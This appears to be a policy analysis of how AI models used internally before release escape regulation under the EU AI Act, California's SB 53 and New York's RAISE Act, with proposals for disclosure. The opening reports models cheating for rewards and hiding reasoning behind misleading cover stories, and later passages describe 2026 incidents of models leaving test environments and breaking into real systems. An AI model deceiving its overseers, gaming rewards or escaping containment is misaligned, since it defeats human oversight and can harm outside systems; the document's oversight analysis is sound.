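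Axios reports that more capable models are better at cheating to earn rewards in reinforcement learning, and that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story". Researchers have relied on reading models' written reasoning to catch misbehavior. Some insiders think these problems are fixable, while others want to stop training new models. Several employees feared that executives would put profits before safety.

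An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back even when this was costly, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

The sources were anonymous, so outsiders can't tell how representative they were or examine the tests they described. The article is good evidence that some staff are seriously worried, but much weaker evidence about how dangerous the models are.

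Employees at both companies have also debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. This would prevent public misuse, but it would leave outsiders even less able to find the models' faults. The companies could still use the models for AI research, where a mistake can affect every later model. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

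## Rules and disclosure for AI used before public release

Most AI rules start to apply when a developer offers a model to outsiders, but its own staff may have used the model for months by then. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* that OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before its public release. He also cites a spring 2026 METR report that found the best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones on average. Some models, such as Anthropic's Model 2, may never go on sale.

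Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compared the European Union's rules, state laws in California and New York, and a proposed US federal law, and found that internal use could escape oversight under all four. The federal proposal would let officials demand a developer's code and model weights, but its ban on deployment applies only to models that leave the developer's custody. The two state laws regulate internal use explicitly. Whether the EU's rules cover it depends on how courts interpret a few phrases.

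### What triggers duties in the EU

The EU AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models whose capabilities could cause large-scale harm ("systemic risk"). According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the law presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can add models below that level. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model reaches the threshold or it learns that the model will. The developer must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

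These duties apply to developers that place a model "on the market", which can include some internal use. Lawyers argue about artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 97*, which exempts a company's own model if it is used for "purely internal processes" that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. But under the next sentence, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". A frontier model that only its developer uses seems to fit both sentences.

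There is a good case that AI research is essential to a product. If a company uses a model to write most of its code and generate training data for the next model it will sell, it would struggle to argue that its products don't depend on that model.

Pistillo finds another argument more persuasive. To do research, a model needs access to code, chips and other tools, which make it part of an "AI system". The Act covers a developer that puts an AI system into service for its own use in the EU, and Recital 97 treats a model inside such a system as being on the market. A company that uses the model only in California might still be covered, because the Act also applies to foreign systems whose output people use in the EU. Sharing the research with a European office could be enough. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle these questions.

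The EU also has a voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show they comply with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. The code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. Signatories promise to continue developing or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, and to describe how they have used it to develop other models.

Kwon and Casper note that companies owe this detailed description only when they place a model on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, regulators mainly receive reports of serious incidents and a general account of the company's safety procedures.

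### The dispute over research

Article 2(8) of the Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market or into service. This exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions," according to the text on agora.eto.tech, an archive of AI laws. A separate exemption, Article 2(6), covers AI built and used only for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think it suits models built to study safety, for example, but not models that speed up commercial AI development.

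In summer 2026, models left their test environments and broke into real systems, which raised the question of when testing stops being exempt. The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use "might constitute market placement" and that it would judge each case separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this didn't give companies enough legal certainty. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, argued that the exemption can't create a "regulatory black hole" for an experimental agent that gets out.

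The Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that duties for a model apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". If a company plans to sell a model, the duties therefore cover its development too. The Commission's statement doesn't settle whether the Act applies at all to a model that the company never plans to sell.

The exemption is easier to defend for a model in a sealed test than for one that staff use every day. Because the summer incidents happened during tests, a decision about them might not settle whether the exemption covers everyday internal use, where the strongest models do most of their work for AI companies.

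### The Commission's powers and the expected investigations

According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The law firm WSGR notes that a recent package of amendments postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change these powers.

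Anthropic's revenue was about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so a fine based on that year could exceed $1 billion. A company might accept even a fine that large if it expects a short lead in AI research to determine who wins a much larger market.

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can restrict models. Soares reports that it can ask developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told MLex that it can't keep models off the European market. Even if Soares is right, withdrawing models from sale wouldn't affect a model that its developer has never sold.

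The AI Office also has few people. The unit that evaluates frontier models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Commission sent its first information requests to more than 30 companies, so the unit has about one person per company.

According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents about the incidents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests. In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that these could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission has publicly confirmed only that it is assessing the replies.

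Soares also says that OpenAI failed to file a report that the Act required about an incident in May, when its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. If the Commission continues to hold that the report was required, it has already decided that at least some duties apply during testing.

### California and New York

California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. The two laws have nearly identical provisions on internal use.

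A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risk "resulting from the internal use of its frontier models", including the risk that a model gets around human oversight (Section 22757.12(a)(10) in California and 1421(a)(10) in New York). It must also review its assessments when it decides "to deploy a frontier model or use it extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively", which could refer to the number of users, the amount of compute or how much the developer relies on the results.

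| | EU AI Act and code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover internal use? | Disputed | Yes, explicitly | Yes, explicitly |
| Regular reports on internal risks | None specifically for internal use | Confidential summary every quarter | Confidential summary every quarter |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours |
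| Must developers register? | They notify the Commission of the largest models | No | Yes, every two years |

Both states cut the deadline to 24 hours if an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. California also protects employees who report risks, if their job is to manage those risks. New York's law has no such protection.

A model's entire period of internal use can fall between two quarterly summaries. If staff use each model for two months before its release, about a third of models will reach the public before the next summary is due. Kwon and Casper add that the states receive summaries instead of the underlying test results and have no independent way to check the summaries. The public learns even less, because companies don't have to publish a report on a model until outsiders get access to it.

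### What the companies promise

Companies have their own safety frameworks, which tie precautions to capability thresholds. Pistillo quotes the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google's Frontier Safety Framework. The table gives their thresholds for automating AI research and their main safeguards.

| Framework | Threshold | Main safeguard |
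|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | AI speeds up AI research, including work on its own capabilities | Stronger security, then a halt to development at the highest level until safeguards are ready |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | AI can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | Stronger security and a written case that the company has controlled the risk of misaligned goals |
| Google, version 3.0 | AI progress becomes much faster than in the past | Stronger security and a safety review before large-scale internal use |

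Anthropic and Google also set higher thresholds. Anthropic's covered AI that dramatically speeds up the growth of effective training compute. Google's covered AI that can automate the work of any Google team working on AI capabilities, at "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs".

That condition about cost matters for expensive AI. If a team costs $10 million a year and an AI can do all its work for $100 million, the AI wouldn't cross Google's higher threshold. But a company in a close race might still pay for the AI if it worked much faster than the team. A threshold that depends on cost could therefore remain uncrossed while companies use the AI only for research valuable enough to justify the expense.

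These frameworks change often. OpenAI says it has since adopted new safety requirements, and Anthropic now publishes risk reports that cover internal models such as Model 2. System cards, the documents that companies publish with new models, sometimes mention earlier internal use. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 described growing use by staff late in training. But companies choose what to include, so outsiders can't easily compare the cards.

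### Why training compute is a poor trigger

Regulators like to use training compute as a threshold because developers can estimate it before training a model. The threshold rests on the assumption that more training means more capability, but two developments have weakened that link.

The first is better algorithms. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan says most of the company's 2026 models took fewer. Some of the most capable models in the world may fall outside the definition, though that could depend on how a company counts later rounds of training. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, and the Commission can correct mistakes by adding other models.

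The second is inference. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute of a larger one needs about 25 times as much inference to match it. The ratio is only 14 in the paper's main example, where models trained with about 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens to reach a given score on a science test and models trained with 10^25 needed 111,300.

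The value of this trade depends on how often the company will use the model. Suppose a training run above a legal threshold costs $100 million and one below it costs $10 million, but the smaller model needs $25 of inference for a task that costs $1 on the larger one. The cheaper run saves $90 million, which covers the extra inference for 3.75 million tasks. A company with hundreds of millions of customers would soon exceed that number. A research team with 100,000 very valuable tasks would pay only $2.4 million extra, so the threshold does least to constrain the kind of internal use that convex returns favour.

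Extra inference can replace training only up to a point. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores stopped rising after a certain number of tokens, and that models with more training scored higher at any given amount of inference. When he compared two versions of the same open model on a test of scientific programming, the larger one gained about five times as much from each extra token. A small model may therefore fail at the hardest research even with a huge amount of inference, and he concludes that training thresholds are still useful. The falling cost of inference also makes it easier to train new models on the results of long reasoning, as Ord feared, but Ruiloba Portilla's data can't show whether any company has succeeded.

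The EU's code deals with part of this problem. Signatories must reassess a model after important changes to its training, inference compute or access to tools. But the developer decides whether a change is important, and many small changes could add up to a large one without triggering a reassessment.

### Limiting capability by perplexity

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a limit on AI capability. According to The Next Web, they want AI companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise that limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

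Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, its perplexity over *N* tokens is:

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_*N*)^(−1/*N*)

If the model gives every correct token a probability of 25%, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A probability of 50% gives a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so an agreement would set a minimum perplexity that models couldn't go below without further safeguards.

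This has advantages over a limit on training compute. It accounts for better algorithms, and an inspector with access to the model could measure it in a few hours. It could also apply to a model before anyone outside the company uses it.

Kaplan responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's perplexity figures and offering to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

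These objections are persuasive. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at solving problems without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company at the limit could keep improving its model that way. A company could also train a model to do slightly worse on the kind of text inspectors use. Perplexity also doesn't reflect how long a model reasons, so a model that works on a problem for a week gets the same score as one that answers immediately. A compute threshold fails to account for inference in the same way. An agreement would need to combine perplexity with tests of what a model can do when a company spends heavily on running it.

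### What companies could disclose

Three figures would help both to test the economic prediction and to oversee internal use.

**The share of compute spent on internal AI work.** Anthropic's figure of 12% for AI-driven research covers a single week. A better test would be for companies to report each quarter how they split the compute used to run their strongest model among customers, AI research and routine internal work. If chip prices doubled and companies cut routine use but protected research, that would support the prediction, while cutting both equally would count against it. A rise from 12% to 40% would give overseers an early sign that AI was taking over the research.

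Companies could disclose the time between first internal use and release by giving the dates when staff first used a model for real work, when use became widespread and when customers got access. At the recent rate of improvement in TasteVal, a two-month lead increases the compute multiplier by a factor of about 1.6, and a six-month lead by a factor of 4. Companies would have to include models that never go on sale, because leaving them out would hide the longest leads. Safety testing also delays releases, so a long gap supports the economic prediction only if the company was using the model heavily for research in the meantime.

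Companies could report the share of AI research work that humans review, but a simple percentage could be misleading. If people review 950 of 1,000 changes, the share is 95%. But if one of the other 50 is a training method that determines how half the company's research compute is used, weighting the changes by compute gives at most 50%. Companies could also plant known flaws in some of the work and report how many the reviewers find. If reviewers check the most valuable work least thoroughly, concern about delay is probably discouraging checks where mistakes would matter most.

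The review figure would be the most useful to overseers because it directly describes a safeguard. The compute figure best tests the prediction because it shows what companies give up when chips are scarce.

### The case against disclosure

AI companies have good reasons to keep some of this secret. A competitor that learned how a company divides its compute could infer the company's strategy, and might move its own chips from serving customers to research to keep up. Disclosure could then intensify the race that makes companies reluctant to slow down. Announcing the date of first internal use would also warn rivals about the next product.

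Details about internal systems could also help attackers. A list of the models that can change code or start training runs would help a thief choose which accounts to target, and a precise description of how staff review AI work would help someone evade that review.

The cost is small for companies that spend billions of dollars on compute each quarter, but experts' time is scarce. If an expert has 15 hours a week for reviews, three hours of paperwork would take a fifth of that time. Staff might also try to improve the published percentage by approving more work after a quick look.

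Companies can avoid many of these problems by delaying the figures or making them less precise. Once a model is on sale, a company reveals little by reporting how long it used the model internally before release. It could publish its compute shares after a six-month delay and in broad bands, such as 10% to 20%. The most sensitive details could go only to regulators, who already receive confidential summaries in California.

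However, secrecy makes the figures harder to trust. For example, readers of METR's assessment of Anthropic have to rely on METR's judgement because of the company's redactions. If regulators can't inspect the records either, a company that reports honestly may look worse than one that doesn't. Confidential reports therefore need common definitions and occasional inspections, which would require more staff than the AI Office's evaluation unit had in August.
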